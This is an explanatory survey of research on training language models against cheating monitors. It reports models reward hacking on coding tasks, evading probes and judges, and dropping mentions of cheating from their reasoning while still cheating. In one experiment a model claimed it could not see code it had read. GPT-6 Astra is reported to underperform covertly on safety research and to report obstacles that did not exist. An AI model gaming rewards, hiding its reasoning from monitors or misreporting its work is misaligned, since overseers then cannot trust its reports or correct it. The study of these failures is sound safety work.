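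A commenter called Paul replied to Arbital that reasonable developers would not build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of bad solutions, because it would fail for many other reasons. He agreed with the basic argument but thought it was a problem with that design rather than a general obstacle to safe AI. Reinforcement learning with a monitor is fairly close to the design he rejected, because the policy maximises its test score minus a penalty.

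Programmers could have a system infer a general rule from examples instead of writing a new rule for every case themselves. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and its programmers forbid each in turn. The robot might infer from these bans that it should not break vases at all. But several rules fit the same examples, and the system may learn the wrong one. A monitor that has learned from examples of cheating enforces a general ban of this kind, and it too may have learned only part of what its developers meant to forbid.

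### Plain penalties on Qwen3-4B

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such monitors on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model trained on 992 medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A loophole let the model's program substitute its own version of the function that ran the tests, so that a wrong solution passed.

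The researchers used GRPO, as in the length-penalty experiment, with 16 answers to each problem and 400 training steps, and ran each set-up with ten random seeds. They counted a run as reward hacking if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. Without a monitor, all ten runs learned to cheat, although the researchers had not prompted or fine-tuned the model to do so.

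The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. On coding answers collected before the monitored runs, it caught 51% of the cheating and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which rated each answer for reward hacking. It had a general description of reward hacking but not of this loophole. It caught 67% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other answers.

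Most runs still learned to cheat under either monitor. After training with the judge, the model solved 12.7% of test problems when the loophole was closed, slightly more than before training but far fewer than a model trained without a loophole. After training with the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

The policy evaded the probe in two stages. It first produced cheating answers that the probe had been unable to recognise from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. This is feature substitution in its ordinary form. Later, once cheating was common, the model's internal activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text. The researchers call this representation evasion and measure it as

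drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the original model's activations

where both models read the same answer. A negative value means that the trained model looks more innocent to the probe even though the text is unchanged. The average drift was −0.24, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1.

Lowering the policy's reward when the probe flagged an answer was enough to produce the drift, even though the training algorithm did not calculate how changes in the activations would affect the probe. The cheating began before the drift, but a developer who examined only the finished model would probably conclude that the drift had caused the cheating.

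When the judge was used, cheating answers increasingly included explanatory text that made them look legitimate. Explanations appeared after the code in 29% of cheating answers with the judge, compared with 5% without it. Each such trait was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single trait explains them.

### Random errors and predictable errors

To separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its weaknesses, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the correct label for every answer and flipping some at random. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

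A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they follow a pattern. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the cheating in the audit distribution. If the first misses at random, every cheating answer has a 90% chance of being penalised, whatever it looks like. If the second always misses one recognisable kind of cheating, a policy that learns to produce only that kind is never penalised. The two monitors perform equally well in a test before training, but by the end of training the first still catches 90% of the cheating and the second catches none.

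Random errors do not make every monitor strong enough. The average reward for cheating under a monitor with 90% accuracy is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earned about

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest attempts pay better in this case, but at 70% accuracy the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 83%. A model that solves fewer problems would need a more accurate monitor.

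Testing a judge before training can reveal little about how well it will work during training. Qwen3 235B and the larger GLM 5.1 scored almost the same beforehand, with 86% and 85% accuracy and the same 67% recall, the share of cheating caught. But when Wong and colleagues used GLM 5.1 as the judge during training, the trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% when they used Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1's accuracy also fell less during training. More capable judges generally held up better, but the study tried only four, too few to establish a rule.

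### Discarding flagged answers

Screening, an alternative to a penalty, removes flagged answers from training. A penalty makes a flagged cheat score worse than an unflagged one, so training directly rewards whatever keeps a cheat from being flagged. Screening removes this comparison because flagged answers get no score. When probes did the flagging, screening eliminated the drift in the model's activations.

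The probe did not eliminate cheating, because the policy could still earn full rewards for cheating that the probe missed. Screening with judges gave no benefit. Wong and colleagues also tried screening with perfect labels, and the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The labels covered only answers that overwrote the tests, passed as a result and did not solve the problem. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full rewards. This taught the model to overwrite tests, which it could then do on problems it could not solve. The labels were accurate but covered too little of the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove.

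One remedy is to flag attempted cheating whether or not it succeeds. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained to detect attempts with probes trained to detect only successful cheating. When the model could edit the tests, probes trained on attempts scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest answer to the same problem 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Probes trained only on successes did so 13% to 65% of the time, and most were worse than chance because their training had labelled failed attempts as not cheating.

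### Stronger penalties and higher recall

A penalty must be large and frequent enough to remove the benefit of cheating. In the basic set-up of Wong and colleagues, a flagged cheat kept 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, so the model lost nothing by trying to cheat on a problem it could not solve. Smaller or rarer penalties did not reduce cheating.

The researchers measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs cheated (a correlation of −0.65), but the activations drifted further from what the probe could detect (a weaker correlation of −0.24). At the extreme, with a double-strength penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model wrote only useless answers that earned almost no reward but avoided the penalty.

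A lower threshold for flagging also raises recall but causes more false alarms. For the probe on coding answers, lowering it raised recall from 51% to 88% and false alarms from about 10% to 40%. False alarms waste training data under screening, and under a penalty they also push the model to change how it represents honest answers. In one run with a low threshold, the model never learned to cheat, but the probe's recall on a fixed set of cheating answers fell from 89% to 48%. Developers would not have noticed this decline from the model's output, and the probe would have missed about half of any later cheating.

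Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, cheating did not emerge and the activations did not drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the average drift was −0.32, at least as bad as with the original probe. The method also requires developers to let a model learn to cheat and then repeat the training, which is probably too expensive for large models.

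Better judges also take more compute, because a large model must read every answer. Letting the judge reason before scoring did not reliably help. It made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### Easier problems

The researchers also replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the hard set. Cheating also began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the lower rate was not just due to the later start.

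A likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If a cheating answer is the only one of 16 that passes, it scores about 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, and training strongly reinforces it. If seven honest answers also pass, the cheating answer scores only 1 standard deviation above the average, and training reinforces each of those seven just as much.

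Models trained on easier problems scored about 4 percentage points higher on average on the hard test problems, even in runs where the model cheated. This approach is limited because developers sometimes need a model to learn tasks it can hardly do yet, and those tasks may have few suitable easier versions.

### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in two other tasks. In both, they lowered the monitor's threshold and made the problems easier. They also used screening with the probe and a more capable model as the judge.

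In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The model learned to agree with patients too often, a form of sycophancy. In the biography task, the reward combined the number of facts, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. The number of facts had double weight, and the model learned to invent facts.

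| Task | Monitor | Plain penalty | Improved set-up, change in reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | no reduction | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical | Judge | some reduction | −23.2 percentage points |
| Biography | Probe | no reduction | −9 percentage points |
| Biography | Judge | no reduction | −86.2 percentage points |

The changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical task, both improved set-ups reduced sycophancy to the level found after training without the loophole. The probe lowered medical performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not affect it.

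The medical probe shows why accuracy is a poor guide. Lowering its threshold raised recall from 18% to 75% and false alarms from 10% to 48%, but accuracy only fell from 62% to 61%. A developer judging by accuracy alone would have had no reason to choose the lower threshold, even though only that version worked.

The biography probe caught 68% of invented facts in its test data but only about 30% of the reward hacking that emerged during training. Screening and easier subjects made its results slightly worse, although they had helped in another task.

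Even with the improved judge, the biographies were less truthful than those from training without the loophole. The average truth score was 0.11 without a monitor, 0.32 with the judge, and 0.49 when the loophole was removed. Wong and colleagues counted a biography as reward hacking if it scored above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for truth, so many biographies could contain a lot of false claims without meeting that definition.

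These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, and from loopholes the researchers already knew about. The researchers also chose some thresholds using labelled examples from the same tasks, which would be harder for developers who do not know what kind of cheating to expect.

### The same monitor score with 9% and 94% cheating

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that the monitor's score can be the same whether a model rarely cheats or almost always does. A developer therefore can't judge success from a falling score alone during training.

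Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on short Python problems. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden ones. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer to the visible test. The monitor was based on the idea that such an answer is available before any real reasoning. It cut off the model's reasoning early, sampled four immediate answers, and measured how often they matched the final answer. One version of the monitor averaged the results from five points in the reasoning. Another version used less compute by measuring at a single point, a quarter of the way through.

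The penalty depended on how an answer's score ψ compared with those of the seven other answers to the same problem:

training reward = test reward − max(0, (ψ − group average) / group standard deviation)

All six runs finished with a median score of zero:

| Monitor | Run | Median score | Passed only the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
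| Five points | 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points | 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One point | 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One point | 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One point | 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

Zhou and Tao counted an answer as cheating if it passed only the visible test, although a few such answers may have been honest attempts with mistakes. Runs with the same version of the monitor differed only in their random seed. In the runs with the most cheating, the model had learned to begin with general planning and settle on its answer later, which lowered the score without changing what the final program did.

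The penalty made a score of zero easy to reach. It punished only answers that settled earlier than others in their group, so training always favoured settling later, without directly favouring honest programs. Average scores were no more informative than medians. With the single-point monitor, the run with the most cheating averaged 0.02, while the other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

A third monitor, a probe, worked when Zhou and Tao tested it on activations from the end of the model's code, but during training it read activations from a later position. Its score there was almost zero from the first step, so it had practically no effect, and the model cheated in at least 95% of answers in each of the three runs. Developers can catch this fault by checking that the monitor gives different scores to honest and cheating answers at the position where it will be used during training.

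Three runs for each monitor are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong, but they show that a model can get a low score from the monitor and still behave badly. The hidden tests could detect this because they did not affect the reward or the monitor. Developers need a separate test of this kind, and it stops being separate if they later train on its results.

### Whether to train on internal signals

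Developers can also use probes to audit a finished model, for example by looking for signs of deception. Some researchers therefore oppose any use of them in training. They argue that if developers train against a probe and bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may only have changed its activations, and the developers can no longer use the probe to find out which.

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, argued that experiments should settle whether to use internals this way. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Internal signals might also reveal things that are hard to judge from a model's answer, such as whether it acted well only because it detected a test. He thought it was still an open question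 whether probes are reliable enough to be worth protecting as an auditing tool.

Nanda was more worried about probes that developers retrain throughout training. A model may evade a fixed probe while keeping the information in a form that a new probe can detect. If developers keep updating the probe, training repeatedly removes the form that the latest probe detects, and may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. This resembles iterative erasure in word vectors, except that the model itself can move the information. He acknowledged, however, that retraining would probably make the penalty more effective.

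Commenters on the post objected that companies will not wait for such experiments. One expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to stop reward hacking unless someone had already shown that it hides the problem. Nanda thought the engineering was too awkward for this to happen soon, but another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

The strongest results in favour of probes come from Jiang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a probe's score between 0 and 1. Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, only 1–5% did, and the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. Only 16–17% of attempts were honest solutions that also passed the hidden tests, up from 3–6% without the penalty.

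Weak penalties worked badly, as they had in the Qwen3-4B experiments. With λ at 0.5, a detected cheat still earned a reward of at least 0.5, more than an honest failure, and 81% of passing solutions were cheats. The prompts also included an instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so the model was cheating on request from the start. That may be easier to remove than a strategy the model discovers through training.

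Other work suggests that the outcome depends on how strong the penalties are. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) tried many strengths of the probe penalty and of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. According to Zhou and Tao, cheating and evasion were common when the KL penalty was weak, and honest policies appeared when both penalties were strong enough. However, Jiang and colleagues reduced cheating to 2.8% of passing solutions with λ at 10, even at the weak KL setting that Zhou and Tao used.

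Researchers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's answers. This rules out representation evasion, because the probe no longer uses activations from the model being trained. The policy can still learn to write answers that the probe misjudges. Wong and colleagues note that many studies in this area use frozen copies, and they list Prasad and colleagues (2026) and Cundy and Gleave (2025) among those who have used probes as rewards.

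The Qwen3-4B experiments give each side some support. The drift was mostly confined to the layer the probe read and one nearby, which suggests that probes elsewhere in the model could still work. But in the run where recall fell to 48%, the model behaved well while the probe became less useful for auditing, which is what the critics fear.

A compromise is to train against one monitor and keep others for auditing, but this works only if the others have different weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues used a penalty based on the words in the model's code. The policy learned to evade it, but a probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheating. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, by contrast, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the policy had never encountered fell by 30% to 34%.

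## Written reasoning after unwanted thoughts were penalised

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a model that goes on to cheat sometimes states its plan there. Developers can use this text to detect cheating, and they can also lower the reward whenever the text mentions it. When they do, the banned feature is the mention of cheating, the target property is the cheating itself, and the substitute is reasoning that leads to the same cheating without mentioning it.

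### Reasoning as evidence

Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so it can teach a model to keep signs of misconduct out of its answers without directly teaching it to keep them out of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning may therefore contain information that training discourages in answers, such as an intent to misbehave. When a monitor flags such a passage, developers can block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

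*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have to write out intermediate steps to solve difficult problems. Models also struggled to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. The first reason doesn't apply to easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down.

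OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

Developers still have reasons to penalise unwanted thoughts in written reasoning. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues mention pressure from customers and regulators in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), since a company that shows reasoning to users wants it to be presentable. Developers might also hope that a model will stop cheating if it stops writing about cheating.

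### Penalising mentions of cheating

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward. According to Zhou and Tao, the team showed that penalising unwanted thoughts can suppress visible evidence of cheating faster than it suppresses the cheating itself.

An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a model solves 30% of its programming problems honestly, but can always pass by tampering with the tests. A pass earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.9 points if its reasoning mentions tampering. The average rewards are:

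- honest attempt: 0.3
- tampering that the reasoning mentions: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- tampering that the reasoning does not mention: 1

Without the penalty, tampering earns 1 point whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so training favors neither kind. With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more than tampering that the reasoning mentions, but tampering that it doesn't mention earns the most. If the model rarely tampers without first writing out the plan, the penalty may make it more honest for a while. Once the model tampers a few times without mentioning it, training reinforces that behavior instead.

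The monitor flags fewer answers in either case, so developers again need a separate check, such as hidden tests, to tell which has happened.

Skaf and colleagues found that when they penalised particular words in a model's reasoning, the model used other words instead and solved the task the same way.

### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the task

Not every reward on reasoning is likely to have this effect. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Tao summarise, distinguish rewards on reasoning that align with the reward on the outcome, are orthogonal to it or conflict with it. A coding model could be trained with any of the three.

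Suppose developers reward reasoning that works through a few inputs by hand, and this also helps the model write correct programs. The reward for the reasoning and the reward for correct programs are then aligned, because the same change in the reasoning raises both. A penalty for switching between languages while reasoning is probably orthogonal to the program reward, because it doesn't affect whether the program passes, and a monitor can still read the plan. A penalty for mentioning test tampering is in conflict with the program reward if tampering still earns full marks, because the model can then get the highest total reward only by tampering without saying so.

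The classification therefore depends on the task as well as on what developers penalise. If they protect the tests from tampering, the penalty for mentioning tampering no longer conflicts with the task reward. An aligned reward can also come to conflict with the task reward if the model discovers a shortcut. The model may then write out the worked inputs to collect the aligned reward but use the shortcut in its program.

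The prediction held for conflicting rewards on MBPP, a public set of short Python problems, where Kaufmann and colleagues found that such rewards could preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. Zhou and Tao also cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that adversarial incentives in training made models harder to monitor even after controlling for task accuracy. This makes it less likely that the models became harder to monitor just because their ability changed.

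### Penalties on answers that change the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, reports experiments in which a penalty on the final answer also changed the reasoning, an effect it calls feedback spillover. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, the small model from the coding experiments, on text puzzles.

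In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects activate a detector, then give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation only. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning as well.

This might mean only that the model had become less likely to write one word anywhere. A second experiment tested a broader penalty. The model had to submit its answer to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the expected answer so that a correct solution would fail. To pass, the model had to read the expected answer from the program's code or change the code. A language model acting as judge penalised explanations that mentioned reading the code. The judge did not see the model's reasoning or the commands it ran.

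During training, the model mentioned reading the code less often, both in its explanations and in its reasoning. In most attempts it claimed it could not see the code, even though it read the code in the same turn. The pass rate averaged 82.6% with the penalty and 93.8% without it. Honest solutions could not pass, so the penalty seems to have reduced cheating somewhat, but it reduced discussion of cheating much more. In one run that lasted four times as long, the judge found even less such discussion in the reasoning, and the pass rate was 87%.

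The researchers suggested two reasons why penalising a model's answers can also change its reasoning. First, the same parameters produce both, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning too. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the answer contains a penalised word 80% of the time when the reasoning contains that word, and 20% of the time otherwise. If each answer containing the word loses 1 point, the average losses are 0.8 and 0.2. Training therefore favours reasoning without the word by 0.6 points, even though the penalty applies only to the answer.

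To deal with shared parameters, the researchers trained separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, an idea they adapted from a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In the detector puzzle, the separation sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied greatly between runs. The researchers considered this some evidence for the method. In the experiment with the checking program, using two models made training take 30% longer, and they expected that a smaller answer model could reduce this overhead.

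Separate models do not remove the 0.6-point incentive in the example, because the first model still earns more when its reasoning leads to an answer without the word. In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers proposed a change to the training rule that would remove it. The ordinary rule changes the parameters by

(task reward + answer score) × (g₁ + g₂)

where the answer score is zero or negative, g₁ is the change that would make the sampled reasoning more probable, and g₂ is the change that would do the same for the answer. The proposed rule is

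task reward × g₁ + (task reward + answer score) × g₂

The reasoning is then rewarded only for the task, while the penalty still applies to the answer. But with a single model, g₂ changes parameters that also produce the reasoning, so the researcher suggested combining the new rule with separate models. The note reports no test of this combination.

Several commenters questioned how far the results would extend to larger models. A model that distinguishes clearly between its reasoning and its answer might show less spillover, and Qwen3-4B may hardly distinguish them. The cheating also required little reasoning, so the model lost almost nothing by leaving that reasoning out. Harder cheating might force it to write down more of its plan. However, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Tao cite, found that when penalising a model's answers changes its reasoning, the change can carry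 over from one task to another.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's policy is not to grade reasoning directly during reinforcement learning, because its earlier research showed that models could learn to omit incriminating thoughts. The company restated this rule in training guidelines published on 29 September 2026. The guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

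Following the rule has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses in Anthropic's training of its Claude models. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of the older Opus 4 could also be graded, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

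In that article, Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built an automated system to look for such errors and found some of its own. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

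OpenAI had shown the draft to Redwood, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The two main pieces of evidence it describes are that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The reviewer said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him about deploying these models.

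The remaining concern was about rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalised only those mentions, this would affect 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in the graders' average scores. But training at a large company involves so many attempts that these penalties could still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before.

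OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to reasoning. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models. Several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties tested, but pointed out that a rare admission might disappear faster than the general tone changes.

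Simple checks could have caught the larger of these errors. Redwood Research suggested inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, so developers would need to inspect the end of training separately. They could also change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes. This test can run automatically on many examples, and it resembles the one auditors use to test for influence in pricing models.

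Preventing accidental grading may not address the largest source of pressure. Redwood considered it very plausible that spillover from answers had a greater effect on OpenAI's models than the small amount of accidental grading. Developers also train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass from one generation to the next. One Redwood researcher guessed that spillover was a major cause in Anthropic's case, because Claude models do not strongly separate reasoning from answers and sometimes reason in the answer itself.

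### Less informative reasoning without a penalty

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease". One concern is that Astra can alter its reasoning on request, which earlier models could rarely do. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra changed it as instructed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

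This reversed an encouraging earlier result. OpenAI had found that models had less control over their reasoning the longer they reasoned, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one open model's score on this measure more than tenfold.

Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and in some simulated attacks it issued commands without writing any reasoning. OpenAI stressed that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of steganographic reasoning, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary and seemingly unrelated text. The company inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the model could not yet consistently obscure its methods on complicated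 problems.

Written reasoning can become less transparent even when it isn't penalised. More capable models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Inc. Russia reports on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which linked less transparent reasoning to greater capability, changes in architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one such architectural change, which lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of reasoning. This seems to improve performance, but it may leave less of the work in the text.

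Saving computing power can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model used more computing power to produce its answers. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax, and a company with millions of users has a strong incentive to avoid it.

These explanations make it hard to say whether Astra's reasoning is a case of feature substitution. OpenAI identified training methods among the causes, and these could include spillover from penalties on answers. To separate the causes, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with an otherwise identical version trained without those penalties.

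The same uncertainty applies to a problem OpenAI later found in Astra's safety research, described in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In a controlled test, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when a matched task was presented as capabilities work.

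Commenting on the results, Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model considered the tasks dubious but avoided refusing them openly. He also saw the behaviour as an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. This would be a case of substitution if penalties on open refusals had caused the underperformance.

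OpenAI has kept its rule against grading reasoning, but it no longer relies on the rule alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company measures monitorability during training and again before deployment, and that its monitors use a model's actions as well as its reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.
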